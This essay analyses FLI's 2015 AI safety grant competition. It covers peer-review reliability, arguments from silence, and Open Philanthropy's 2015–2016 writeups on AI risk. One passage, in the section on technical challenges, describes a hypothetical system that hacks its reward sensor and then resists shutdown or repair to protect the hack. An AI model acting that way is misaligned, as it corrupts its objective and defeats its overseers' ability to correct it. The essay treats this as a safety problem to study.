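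Some funders now give reviewers this kind of power formally, through a "golden ticket" that lets one person advance a proposal the others would reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea by applying two selection rules to 10,625 rejected submissions to a machine learning conference. The first rule picked papers whose highest score stood well above the second highest, after adjusting for the average. The second picked papers with the best average score. When each rule filled extra places equal to 10% of the number accepted, the second rule's papers ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for later citations than the first rule's. The first rule did about as well as a lottery.

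That is a reason to doubt that a lone enthusiast usually sees something the others have missed. It is weaker evidence about Amodei, who had to persuade people rather than just give a high score. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a proposal draws attention to a neglected problem, and Wang could find citation data for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

Open Philanthropy's money mattered at least as much as its adviser's help. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Its $1,186,000 divided by eight is about $148,000, almost exactly the average project grant, so the estimate is plausible. FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. Open Philanthropy did not name these projects or the four that Amodei had helped, and the two groups may overlap. If both estimates are right, between 8 and 12 of the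 winners (22% to 32%) were funded because of Amodei's help or Open Philanthropy's money.

The eight were not obviously worse than the rest. Open Philanthropy judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Wang describes a larger comparison with a similar result. A temporary increase in funding let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute award 165 grants that would normally have ranked too low to fund. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the usual standard.

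### Would another panel have chosen the same projects?

The best recent evidence on agreement between reviewers comes from Norway. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and calculated reliability from the 89,284 that were complete enough to use. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. A single review had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

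Averaging several reviews helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

`R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)`

If the correlation between reviewers' scores (r) is 0.25, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". The Norwegian funders used between three and five reviews per application on average, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. They would have needed at least eight to reach 0.75. Subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than average, though one might expect them to agree more.

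FLI's scores are not public, so outsiders can't calculate the same figure for 2015. If its first round was as reliable as the Norwegian averages and the scores followed a bell curve, a second, independent panel would have invited about 36 to 43 of the same 75 applicants. Choosing 75 at random would match about 19. The overlap could have been lower, because FLI's reviewers had so little to read, and Hesselberg and colleagues found slightly more disagreement when reviews were less thorough.

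An Australian study by Graves and colleagues, which Wang summarizes, made a similar calculation from actual panel scores. It found that with different reviewers, 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would always have been funded. Discussion doesn't reliably make scores more consistent. In a 2012 experiment that Wang also cites, two panels discussed the same 65 proposals, and their final scores agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

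Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for a European fellowship and training programme. They thought this might be partly because the proposals were generally of high quality. But agreement between reviewers doesn't always make a ranking reliable. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers differed least had the least reliable reviews, because its applications all received similar scores.

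That matters for FLI's second round, where every proposal had already made the top quarter. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies that found low reliability had looked only at a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and that reliability was better across the full range. Telling a good proposal from a hopeless one is easier than ranking 75 decent ones, so luck probably played a larger part in the second round than the Norwegian averages suggest.

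### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

A bias against novelty would be worse than random error for a historian who hopes that grants reveal problems the agendas missed, because it would remove the proposals about those problems rather than proposals at random.

There is some evidence of such a bias. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. But all of these grants were up for renewal, so reviewers could already see how the work had turned out, whereas FLI's reviewers were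 judging plans.

Averaging may be part of the cause. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, which puts them at a disadvantage when a funder simply averages the scores. This seems to conflict with Wang's result, where averages did well, but Wang measured typical citations, while the case for backing unusual ideas depends on a few rare successes.

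Other findings are less discouraging. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) analysed applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and found no statistical association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues review evidence on both sides in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). The European Research Council appeared to favour applicants with conventional records over those with a history of risky work. But competitive grants seem to lead to more novel papers than block funding, which institutions receive without competing project by project. The difference seems to be larger when the researchers are senior and well known.

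FLI tried to protect unusual work by allowing high-risk projects if the possible benefit was also very high. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. The winners included Steunebrink, who rejected the field's usual reliance on proofs, and Christiano, whose approach to oversight was quite new. If FLI's panel penalized novelty, it did not do so enough to exclude all such projects. A more precise estimate would require the rejected proposals.

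### Opinion and procedure in the portfolio

The larger groups of projects are the best evidence of what people thought was important. Five teams at five universities won grants for robustness, failure detection and security, and five more projects were about learning what people want. Groups that size are unlikely to be the result of one reviewer's enthusiasm, and a different panel would probably have funded similar groups, though with some different recipients. The RFP had encouraged these topics, so the groups partly reflect agreement between applicants and the people who wrote it.

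The large share for policy also reflects opinion, but mostly what FLI thought before anyone applied. FLI invited proposals for centres only on AI policy and forecasting, and set a higher funding range for them. It also offered centre applicants substantial feedback on their first proposals, which it generally didn't offer to others. Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was at the top of the range in one version of the RFP. Reviewers still had to approve it, but they could not have given the same amount to a research centre on verification, for example, because the call had no such category.

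Most differences in grant size are due to procedure. The sums depended on how much applicants requested, after FLI had urged them to request less, and on how much the panel then cut. Russell received 17 times as much as Sotala, but that doesn't show that reviewers thought his problem was 17 times as important. Procedure probably also explains much of the shortage of deep learning work, though the evidence is Open Philanthropy's guess and rules that would have had that effect.

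A project is hardest to interpret when no other funded project shared its subject. Roff's was the only one devoted to weapons, and Veloso's was the only one mainly about explanation. Both applicants had clearly considered their problems, but different reviewers could easily have rejected either proposal. The same is true of Wellman and Parkes, whose projects are the best evidence that the grants went beyond the agendas.

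## What the absence of a topic from the portfolio can show

If the panel had rejected Wellman's proposal, nothing in the public record would show that anyone had applied to study market panics. A historian with only the list of winners might conclude that nobody in AI safety was thinking about the subject in 2015. That would be an argument from silence, an inference that something did not exist, or that nobody knew of it, because a record does not mention it.

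People make such inferences every day and are often right. Someone who doesn't see a colleague's car in the car park assumes the colleague is out. In one story, Sherlock Holmes notices that a dog didn't bark in the night and concludes that it knew the intruder. These inferences work because the car would normally be visible and the dog would have barked at a stranger. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, takes a general test from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Silence about a claim is good evidence against it only for someone who can say that they would have heard by now if it were true.

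### When historians can trust a silence

The philosopher Timothy McGrew turned this test into a calculation in "The Argument from Silence" (2014), which Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains and extends. Suppose no source mentions some event. If it did happen, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is it that they recorded it? And if they recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know about it? Multiplying the answers gives a rough chance that a mention would exist today:

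`P(mention) ≈ P(noticed) × P(recorded, if noticed) × P(survived, if recorded)`

If each of the three probabilities is 90%, their product is 73%, and a historian who started with a 50% probability that the event never happened should raise it to 79%. If each is 67%, the product is only 30%, and the historian should raise it only to 59%.

Milstead applies this to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. Papias's own books are lost, so for us to have evidence that he knew these Gospels, both he and Eusebius had to notice them, record them and leave a text that survived, which makes six probabilities. Using figures generous to Cassels, Milstead puts the combined probability under 4%, so an undecided reader's confidence in Cassels's claim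 should rise only from 50% to about 51%. Cassels's argument is also weak because Eusebius was mainly interested in books whose status was in dispute, and had little reason to note that somebody had used a Gospel that everyone accepted.

Finding nothing is often much stronger evidence in archaeology than in the search for fossils. Wallach describes excavations in the 1930s at a mound that scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai. The excavators found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars accepted this as showing that the conquest of Ai in the Book of Joshua had not happened. A town leaves huge amounts of pottery and stone, and a careful dig will find some of it. If the chance of detecting remains is 80%, and there is a 10% chance that stray ones are there anyway, finding nothing is 4.6 times as likely at an empty site as at an inhabited one. The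 chance of detecting fossils may be only 10%, which lowers the ratio to 1.1, so finding none is hardly evidence at all.

### The three conditions in FLI's competition

A problem appears in the portfolio only if someone noticed it, wrote a proposal about it, and won a grant. Its absence therefore doesn't show that nobody in the field had considered it in 2015.

Most problems that worried more than a handful of people had probably been noticed by someone who might have applied to the competition. It drew applicants from many countries and several disciplines. The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, a set of answers for applicants, encouraged people in industry and independent researchers to apply, and promised that a lack of academic credentials would not disqualify anyone.

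It is less certain that those people would have written a proposal. A first-round summary took only a page, which makes it more likely. But FLI's limit on full proposals meant that a researcher with three worries had to drop at least two of them. FLI also preferred work that ordinary funders wouldn't support, which creates the same difficulty as Eusebius's habits, because the topics most likely to be missing include familiar ones. For example, FLI listed privacy as a sample topic in its RFP, yet none of the 37 projects had it as its main subject. Someone arguing from silence would wrongly conclude that nobody had considered privacy.

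Survival is the least well met of the three conditions. Only about one proposal in eight won, and FLI has never released the losing ones, though they may still exist in somebody's files. That survival rate is still about five times the estimate Milstead uses for ancient Greek documents, which is about 2.5%. But FLI's panel rejected proposals partly because of their subject, whereas a library fire destroys documents regardless of subject.

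Anyone who has read the applications is in a much stronger position to draw conclusions from a topic's absence. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) treats the argument from silence as a move in a debate, whose force depends on the perceived authority of the person making it and on whether the audience will accept it. That describes well how such arguments persuade people, but how much they deserve belief depends on what the person has read. If Open Philanthropy, whose staff read first-round proposals, reported seeing none on some topic, its report would deserve much more belief than the same claim from an equally respected historian who had only the list of winners.

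### How much a missing topic changes the odds

FLI's competition funded 37 of about 300 applications, an overall success rate of about 12%. Most historical cases have no comparable figure. John Lange, who wrote on arguments from silence in the 1960s, thought it might be impossible to measure the probabilities these arguments depend on, in which case historians would have to rely on hunches.

Suppose k people applied on the same topic, and each had that chance of winning, independently of the others. The topic is missing from the portfolio only if all of them lost:

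`P(topic missing) = (1 − 0.123)^k`

If nobody applied, the probability that the topic is missing is 1. Dividing 1 by the probability above gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the topic's absence is if nobody applied than if k people did. The last column of the table shows how the absence should change the beliefs of someone who at first thought the two possibilities equally likely.

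| Applications on the topic | Chance that none wins | Likelihood ratio | Probability that nobody applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 5 | 52% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10 | 27% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 20 | 7% | 14 | 93% |

A ratio of 14 is strong evidence, stronger than in the archaeological example. But it depends on 20 applications, one in every 15 that FLI received, so a topic's absence is that informative only if the topic is broad. A narrow problem like market panics may have attracted only one or two applicants, in which case its absence is almost no evidence. Proposals from close colleagues should also count as fewer, because FLI's limit applied to them jointly.

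The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside knows k. If one historian guesses that a topic would have drawn five applications and another guesses 20, they will get ratios of 1.9 and 14 from the same missing topic. Wallach reports a related argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, because its weight depends on background assumptions that reasonable people judge differently.

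People may also have considered a problem without applying for a grant to work on it. Suppose ten researchers had thought about a problem and each had a one in five chance of applying. Each would then have about a 2.5% chance of both applying and winning, and the problem would be missing from the portfolio 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, so the problem's absence should raise an undecided historian's confidence that nobody had considered it only from 50% to 56%.

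### If the panel had a view of the topic

The calculation so far assumes that every proposal had the same 12.3% chance of being funded. If reviewers disliked a topic, proposals on it had a lower chance, and the topic's absence from the portfolio is weaker evidence that few people proposed it. For example, if each proposal had a 3% chance, 20 proposals on a topic would all be rejected more than half the time.

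Reviewers may also have judged a topic as a whole. Suppose the panel was equally likely to find a topic unpromising and reject every proposal on it, or to like the topic and fund about a quarter of them. An average proposal would still have a 12.3% chance of being funded, but proposals on the same topic would tend to fail together.

| Applications on the topic | Ratio if the panel is neutral | Ratio if each has a 3% chance | Ratio if the panel decides by topic |
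|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the last column the ratio never goes above 2, even with a hundred applications, because half the time the topic had no chance of being funded. This is the most serious problem with arguing from a gap in the portfolio. Extra applications make a topic's absence informative only if their outcomes are roughly independent, and one panel judged all of them.

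A topic's absence can show that few people applied to work on it if the panel compared similar proposals with one another. Suppose the panel wanted variety and funded the best proposal from every group of ten on the same topic. Each proposal would have about the usual chance of winning, but a topic with ten applicants would always be in the portfolio, so a missing topic must have had fewer than ten. The Future of Life Institute planned for the panel to rank all the proposals together by merit, and its rough split of the money covered only whole fields, so no rule guaranteed every topic a place, though the panel may still have cared about variety.

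Similar reasoning applies to a topic that is scarce but not missing. Only two of the 37 project summaries mention deep learning. If 20 of the 300 applications had been on it, a neutral panel would have funded two or fewer about 54% of the time. If 60 had been, that would have happened less than 2% of the time. So either deep learning was a small part of what people proposed, or something in the process worked against it, such as the budget pressure that Open Philanthropy suspected. The arithmetic doesn't show which explanation is right, and a historian who assumed a neutral panel would have ruled out the second without noticing.

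### A known rejection

In one known case, a topic is missing from the portfolio even though someone applied to work on it. After the awards, an applicant said publicly that a proposal on AI containment had failed and that FLI had funded no other containment work. Even before that statement, there was evidence that people had considered the topic, because Russell and colleagues had recommended research on it before the competition opened.

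This case fits the calculation that a topic with a single application had an 88% chance of being missing, so the gap was always weak evidence that nobody had applied. The rejection doesn't show that the panel disliked containment, because most proposals on every subject failed. We also know about it only because one person chose to talk about it, and people who lose grant competitions often keep quiet, so we can't use it to estimate how many other missing topics had applicants.

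### Undone science

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "undone science" for areas of research that are unfunded, incomplete or ignored, but that social movements or other civil society groups often think deserve more work. One of its cases is a dispute over chlorine. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an official US–Canadian commission argued that industry should give up most uses of it. Regulators were assessing chlorinated chemicals one at a time. Campaigners replied that regulators could never finish, because there were tens of thousands of these chemicals, perhaps far more, and called for systematic work on alternatives. A historian who looked only at the research that regulators supported might wrongly conclude that nobody had thought of alternatives.

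The term "undone science" is a useful corrective to the argument from silence because, by definition, somebody has already considered the missing research. It also draws attention to disagreement about whether a gap is worth filling. Frickel and colleagues borrow a distinction between "nonknowledge", a known gap that people think worth filling, and "negative knowledge", which they think dangerous or not worth having. A campaigner can see a gap as nonknowledge while a funder sees the same gap as negative knowledge. The containment applicant evidently thought the subject worth studying, but the panel's view is unknown because it could have rejected the proposal whether or not it agreed.

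Some research is missing because researchers avoided it. One of the studies that Frickel and colleagues bring together drew on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities. They described some formal limits on their work, but more often unwritten ones, which they had learned when they or a colleague had been attacked for crossing them. Some who worked with animals chose mice or flies over primates to avoid becoming a target. A topic avoided in this way never reaches a funder, so even releasing every rejected proposal would not reveal it. A list of grants can't show whether anyone in AI held back like this in 2015, so finding out would require asking researchers.

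The term "undone science" fits FLI badly in other ways. Frickel and colleagues mostly describe outsiders who want research that governments and industry have reasons not to fund. In 2015 the outsiders ran the competition themselves. FLI was a group of volunteers with a cause, and it wanted to pay for research that other funders neglected. In the later book *Undone Science*, Hess, one of the same researchers, includes entrepreneurs among the people who press for change, which is closer to a campaign backed by Tallinn and Musk. On this reading, the 37 *winners* are the undone science, at least as far as FLI could judge what other funders were neglecting.

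It is harder to call the rejected proposals undone science. FLI had far too little money to fund everyone, so it had to turn down topics that its reviewers may have liked very much. If all of those counted as undone science, so would the topics rejected in every grant competition with more applicants than money. A single rejected applicant is also not a movement, though others may have wanted the same research.

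The term also doesn't help with problems that nobody had noticed, which Frickel and colleagues, following the sociologist Matthias Gross, call "nescience". A historian would most like to identify these problems, but can't use a list of grant winners to distinguish them from problems whose applicants lost or problems that researchers chose to leave alone. A funder's written reasons for setting a problem aside can sometimes show at least that someone had considered it.

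## What Open Philanthropy's writeups say was considered and set aside

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy named two concerns about advanced AI that it had not examined closely: that machines would put people out of work, and that AI agents might have some legal or moral standing of their own. It wrote that it might look into them later. It had evidently thought of both problems by that summer, which a list of grants could not have shown.

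The remark comes from the cause report, the overview of AI risk that GiveWell published soon after FLI named its winners. Open Philanthropy described the report as shallow, meaning that staff normally worked for a fixed time and then stopped, even if questions remained. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a later guide to Open Philanthropy's publications, describes the report as the organisation's first brief look at the area, written while it was deciding whether to prioritize AI risk. Karnofsky's two posts of May 2016 came nine months after the report, when Open Philanthropy had already made that decision.

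### What worried Open Philanthropy in 2015

Most of the report's discussion of risk is about losing control of an advanced AI agent, and much of it follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that manages a factory is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy took care to explain that this would happen because the owners had programmed the wrong goal, not because the AI had misunderstood them.

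A shorter passage deals with AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. Governments could use machine learning to analyse huge amounts of surveillance data. Armies or terrorists could use AI in cyberattacks, which would become more dangerous as more physical devices went online. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy, had written about attackers taking over internet-connected cars and using them as weapons. He also thought it would be very hard to control who had AI because, unlike nuclear weapons, AI doesn't depend on any particular raw material.

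The most unusual concern was that nuclear deterrence could become unstable if one country expected another to use an advanced AI system to help run its military operations, or to let the system run them by itself. Deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate, so a country might attack early if, for example, it expected its opponent's AI to find a way to destroy all its missiles at once. Dario Amodei told Open Philanthropy that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also one of the hardest to do anything about.

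Open Philanthropy then wrote that, to its understanding, the most active organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had not made weapons and social control a major focus. It thought people had analysed and debated these risks less than loss of control, but that the risks might be just as important. This comment from the time is useful because historians usually have to infer what a field was neglecting from what its documents lack. It only describes focus, though. People at the Future of Humanity Institute had certainly considered the problem, since Bostrom's proposal for a policy centre, which FLI had just funded, named irresponsible governments as a danger.

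Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders about computer security that month. Its *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) records a conversation on 4 August, and its *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) records another on 19 August. Both conversations were about whether there was security research that would matter only once AI was far more capable, but that might take decades and so ought to start now.

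Open Philanthropy's report also briefly raised a worry about delegating tasks to systems people can't see into. Its example was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and automated trading played a part. The report quoted Steinhardt's warning that if such systems took over high-level decisions in government and the economy, people might lose the ability to understand them or step in. This concern was much broader than the market instability Wellman had won a grant to study.

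### What counted as transformative AI

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI, in the first of the May 2016 posts, requires a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that causes such a transition.
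- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, for about what human workers would cost.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that becomes the main cause of such a transition itself.

The choice of definition affected which problems could count as the most serious. Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A system that only interpreted surveillance footage would not meet that definition, however much power it gave a government, but it could count as transformative AI. The new term therefore covered narrow systems whose dangers someone thinking only about superintelligence might have ignored.

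Karnofsky also set aside the question of whether an AI system might have human-like consciousness or emotions, because he said it didn't bear on AI's impact on the world. That isn't a very good reason, because if an AI system could suffer, its suffering would arguably be part of that impact. This question is the closest either post comes to discussing the moral standing of AI agents.

He considered his estimate of at least 10% within 20 years moderately robust, and was highly confident that a really thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He gave little weight to expert surveys because he thought most respondents had not worked through the question in detail. In the survey he found most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

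Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another AI researcher. With three colleagues, they had listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI could not yet. The list did not seem especially long, and many of the problems seemed like they might have overlapping solutions. The group's opinions together suggested a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky wrote that he could have given a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied.

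This estimate influenced what Open Philanthropy set aside. Karnofsky thought that without it, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority. Given the estimate, most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. He thought self-driving cars, better surveillance and ordinary automation all deserved some attention but mattered much less.

### Misuse, accidents and other risks

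The second post, Karnofsky's case for making AI a priority, divides the risks into misuse, accidents and other risks. Misuse means authoritarians, terrorists or others using transformative AI to gain power. He thought the damage could be almost limitless and perhaps permanent, but he didn't want misuse to dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it should dominate their thinking about other powerful technologies.

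Accidents happen when a capable system pursues its goal in a way nobody expected. The programmers may have specified the goal badly, or the system may fail to notice that its circumstances have changed. Testing might not reveal the problem if the harmful behavior appears only in complicated real situations. Institutions racing to deploy their systems might also take too few precautions. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, since people would try to prevent it, but likely enough to be very important.

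The remaining risks come from the widespread use of AI, without any particular accident or misuse. Karnofsky's main example was automation, which could make inequality much worse and leave many people with poorer jobs or none, though he thought the effects could also be very good. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to focus on this, for three reasons:

- The change would probably be gradual, which would give people opportunities to respond.
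- The worst outcome was less extreme, and less likely to be a global catastrophe.
- Other people were neglecting the subject somewhat less.

Karnofsky added that this could easily change. His point about neglect is fair, since Russell and colleagues had put economics first in their list of priorities. His point about gradual change is weaker, because people can watch a problem grow for decades without agreeing on what to do. He also wrote that unexpectedly fast progress in AI would make it harder for society to adapt to any of these risks.

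Some problems don't fit clearly under either misuse or accidents. For example, a country might attack early because it fears a rival's AI, without anyone misusing AI or an AI malfunctioning. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk given as Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Dewey (2017) instead distinguished "strategic risks", which came from how influential actors would react to advanced AI, from "misalignment risks", which came from AI systems that might not reliably do what people want. The fear that leads to an early attack fits easily under strategic risks.

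Karnofsky also discussed the danger that people like himself, by publicizing AI risk, could prompt exaggerated news stories and then premature regulation. Such regulation might slow down useful AI or drive research underground or abroad, and AI researchers who opposed it might become hostile to any discussion of risk. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had guessed that working in the field would do more to prevent bad regulation than to cause it. Karnofsky was still interested in funding careful policy analysis, but he worried that people with grants to study misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

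He had another argument that could justify doing the technical work first. If researchers found good ways to prevent accidents, people could worry less about them and turn to misuse. If they found that accidents were hard to prevent, the technical work would be even more valuable.

### The technical challenges

Karnofsky listed the technical problems that Open Philanthropy had come across so far and thought might be relevant to accidents:

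- getting AI systems to learn what others value
- stopping learning systems from taking control of their own rewards, having unreasonably far-reaching effects, or following a badly specified reward too literally
- making machine learning more reliable and easier to understand, including when its inputs change
- specifying and proving properties of deep learning and other AI systems
- understanding better, in theory, which properties a powerful AI system should have
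- several problems connected with an approach that Christiano had set out in blog posts

He explained one of them in detail. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games, with the score as its reward. A far more capable system in the real world might discover that it could alter its reward sensor to always show the maximum. It would then have a reason to avoid being shut down or repaired for as long as possible. Mathematically, this is a correct solution to the problem the designers set. The behavior might never appear in testing, because the system would first need to learn a great deal about the world.

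In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy treated reward hacking as a possible reason for less concern. It suggested that a system with a bad goal might just hack its own reward and never do anything that threatened the world. By 2016, Karnofsky was using reward hacking as an example of danger, because of what the system might do to protect the hack. FLI's project summaries don't show this kind of change in anyone's thinking, because they were written once, at the start.

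### What the writeups add to the agendas

Two agendas existed when Open Philanthropy published these texts, one by Soares and Fallenstein and one by Russell and colleagues. The table shows the higher of the two codes that result from applying the coding rule to each agenda. The broad versions are sentences such as "military AI makes war more likely" and "people lose control of AI systems".

| What goes wrong | Writeup | Narrow version | Broad version |
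|---|---|---|---|
| Governments use AI surveillance to control people | 2015 | Listed | Listed |
| Attackers use AI in cyberattacks | 2015 | Listed | Listed |
| AI in military strategy upsets nuclear deterrence | 2015 | Absent | Listed |
| People hand over decisions to opaque systems until they can no longer step in | 2015 | Absent | Listed |
| AI agents have moral standing, and people disregard it | 2015 | Absent | Absent |
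| Automation leaves people with worse jobs or none | 2015 and 2016 | Listed | Listed |
| A few people use very powerful AI to gain lasting power | 2016 | Mentioned | Listed |
| Alarm about AI leads to premature regulation | 2015 and 2016 | Absent | Listed |

Four topics are absent in their narrow form, but some are better examples than others. Solving the control problem that Russell and colleagues describe would mostly remove the worry about opaque systems, because people could still step in. Premature regulation is close to a suggestion in the same document to judge policies partly by whether they avoid stifling desirable technology. Karnofsky added that safety advocates might cause the bad policy themselves, which is useful for a funder to know but hardly a new research problem.

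Nuclear deterrence is a stronger case. Russell and colleagues ask whether autonomous weapons might lead to accidental wars, and how humans can keep meaningful control of them. But a country could fully control its weapons and still frighten its rivals with an AI that was better at strategy. Open Philanthropy made the same distinction, writing that the implications would differ from those of autonomous weapons.

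Moral standing is the only topic absent in both forms. The problem would remain even if researchers solved everything in both agendas, because people could still mistreat an AI system that was safe, reliable and fully under control. But the report contains only a few words on it and no reason for thinking that it matters, so it shows little more than that someone had considered the problem.

Two other documents make the additions look smaller. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the longer text for FLI's applicants, suggests testing ethical systems in complex simulations and adds that researchers should minimize harm to the simulated entities if they have moral standing, which would count as a mention. The other document, Horvitz's *Reflections and Framing* (2014), is a memo for Stanford's hundred-year study of AI (AI100), which Open Philanthropy's cause report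 names along with MIRI as a source of research agendas. The memo's proposed topics include warfare, criminal uses of AI, threats to democracy from systems that covertly persuade voters, and whether machines might one day be conscious. It doesn't discuss nuclear deterrence or what people would owe to a conscious machine.

Horvitz also asked about the dangers of high-speed trading in financial markets and the consequences of automated mechanism design. If his memo counted as an agenda, Wellman's project on market panics would no longer be a clear example of something the agendas had missed, and Parkes's project would be a somewhat weaker example. The memo lists sample topics for a century of study, with a few questions under each, so it is less of a research agenda than the other four. Even so, a prominent AI researcher had raised the danger of automated trading before FLI's competition opened.

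Karnofsky's technical list adds less, because Russell and colleagues had already covered value learning, systems that manipulate their rewards, goals of limited scope, and verification. The clearest exception is understanding how machine learning systems reach their decisions. None of MIRI's six topics is about this, and Russell and colleagues mention transparency only in connection with public debate about weapons. Still, the problem was already known. Horvitz had called for machines that could explain their reasoning, and FLI had funded Veloso's project on explanation. Amodei and colleagues gave this problem one line in June 2016, as related work outside their five problems.

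The writeups and the agendas differ most in emphasis, which the coding rule misses because it records only whether a topic is present. Soares and Fallenstein warned briefly that a few people might gain unprecedented power through AI. Karnofsky made misuse one of his two main categories and wanted institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond. *Concrete Problems* gave misuse only a line and a footnote because it was about accidents. Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 report, so they plainly knew about misuse when they set it aside.

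### Reasons for leaving a problem alone

Less than a year after FLI funded Webb's study of taxes in an automating economy, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would probably not focus on automation. His explanation is better evidence than FLI's grant that a funder had considered the problem.

Webb's grant is good evidence of the problems Webb had considered but, like the other grants, much weaker evidence of what the reviewers had considered. In his three reasons, Karnofsky compares automation with misuse and accidents on how fast the harm would arrive, how bad it could get and how many people were already working on it. It is hard to say that a harm would probably come gradually without some idea of how it would come.

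An applicant can get money by relabelling ordinary research, but Open Philanthropy had nothing similar to gain from naming a problem it did not plan to work on.

A list of grants is least informative about missing topics, and here too written reasons help, because they can show whether a topic was overlooked or deliberately set aside. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* has summaries of the winning projects but doesn't explain why others lost. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) left military uses of AI out of *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, AI100's first report, and explained that they had decided to focus on life in North American cities. They added that they did not mean to minimize the importance of AI in defence and warfare.

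Setting a problem aside is better evidence that someone had thought about it when the writer explains why. Open Philanthropy gives no reasons for setting aside the moral standing of AI agents, so the topic could have come from a quick list of everything anyone could think of. A grant is also better evidence of commitment than a mention in a writeup, since Webb was willing to spend years on automation while Karnofsky gave it a paragraph.

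### Can published reasons be trusted?

Karnofsky was writing for the public about a decision Open Philanthropy had already made, and the second post opens with it. He listed "this series of blog posts" under the organisation's work on a communications strategy, and he hoped to interest people in reducing the risks without making AI look more threatening than beneficial. Someone with these aims might leave out awkward facts, or give better reasons than the ones behind the decision.

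This may have happened with automation. In 2015 Open Philanthropy wrote only that it had not examined the subject closely. In 2016 Karnofsky gave three reasons for paying it less attention, but he described no investigation of it in between. He may have worked the reasons out earlier without publishing them. Or Open Philanthropy may well have been more interested in other risks, and he found the reasons when he had to explain that preference.

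Open Philanthropy's later *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* also suggests that the posts are a poor guide to what changed his mind. In it, he wrote that over several years he had come to see AI risk very differently, particularly the problem of value alignment, which is how to give AI systems the goals people want them to have. He had also changed his mind about many of the people and ideas in effective altruism. The second May post gives roughly equal weight to misuse and accidents, so its readers could not have known how much alignment had mattered to him. He promised in that post to explain separately how his views had developed, so he wasn't hiding this.

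To their credit, the posts include many points that did little to support the decision. Karnofsky wrote that planning for such distant risks might be futile, and that catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, in which case the early work would have wasted resources. He worried that close advisers and the effective altruism community had formed an echo chamber, and he saw few grants that were ready to make. In the first post, he warned that outsiders could not check the discussions behind his 10% estimate, and said he was not aiming to be highly convincing.

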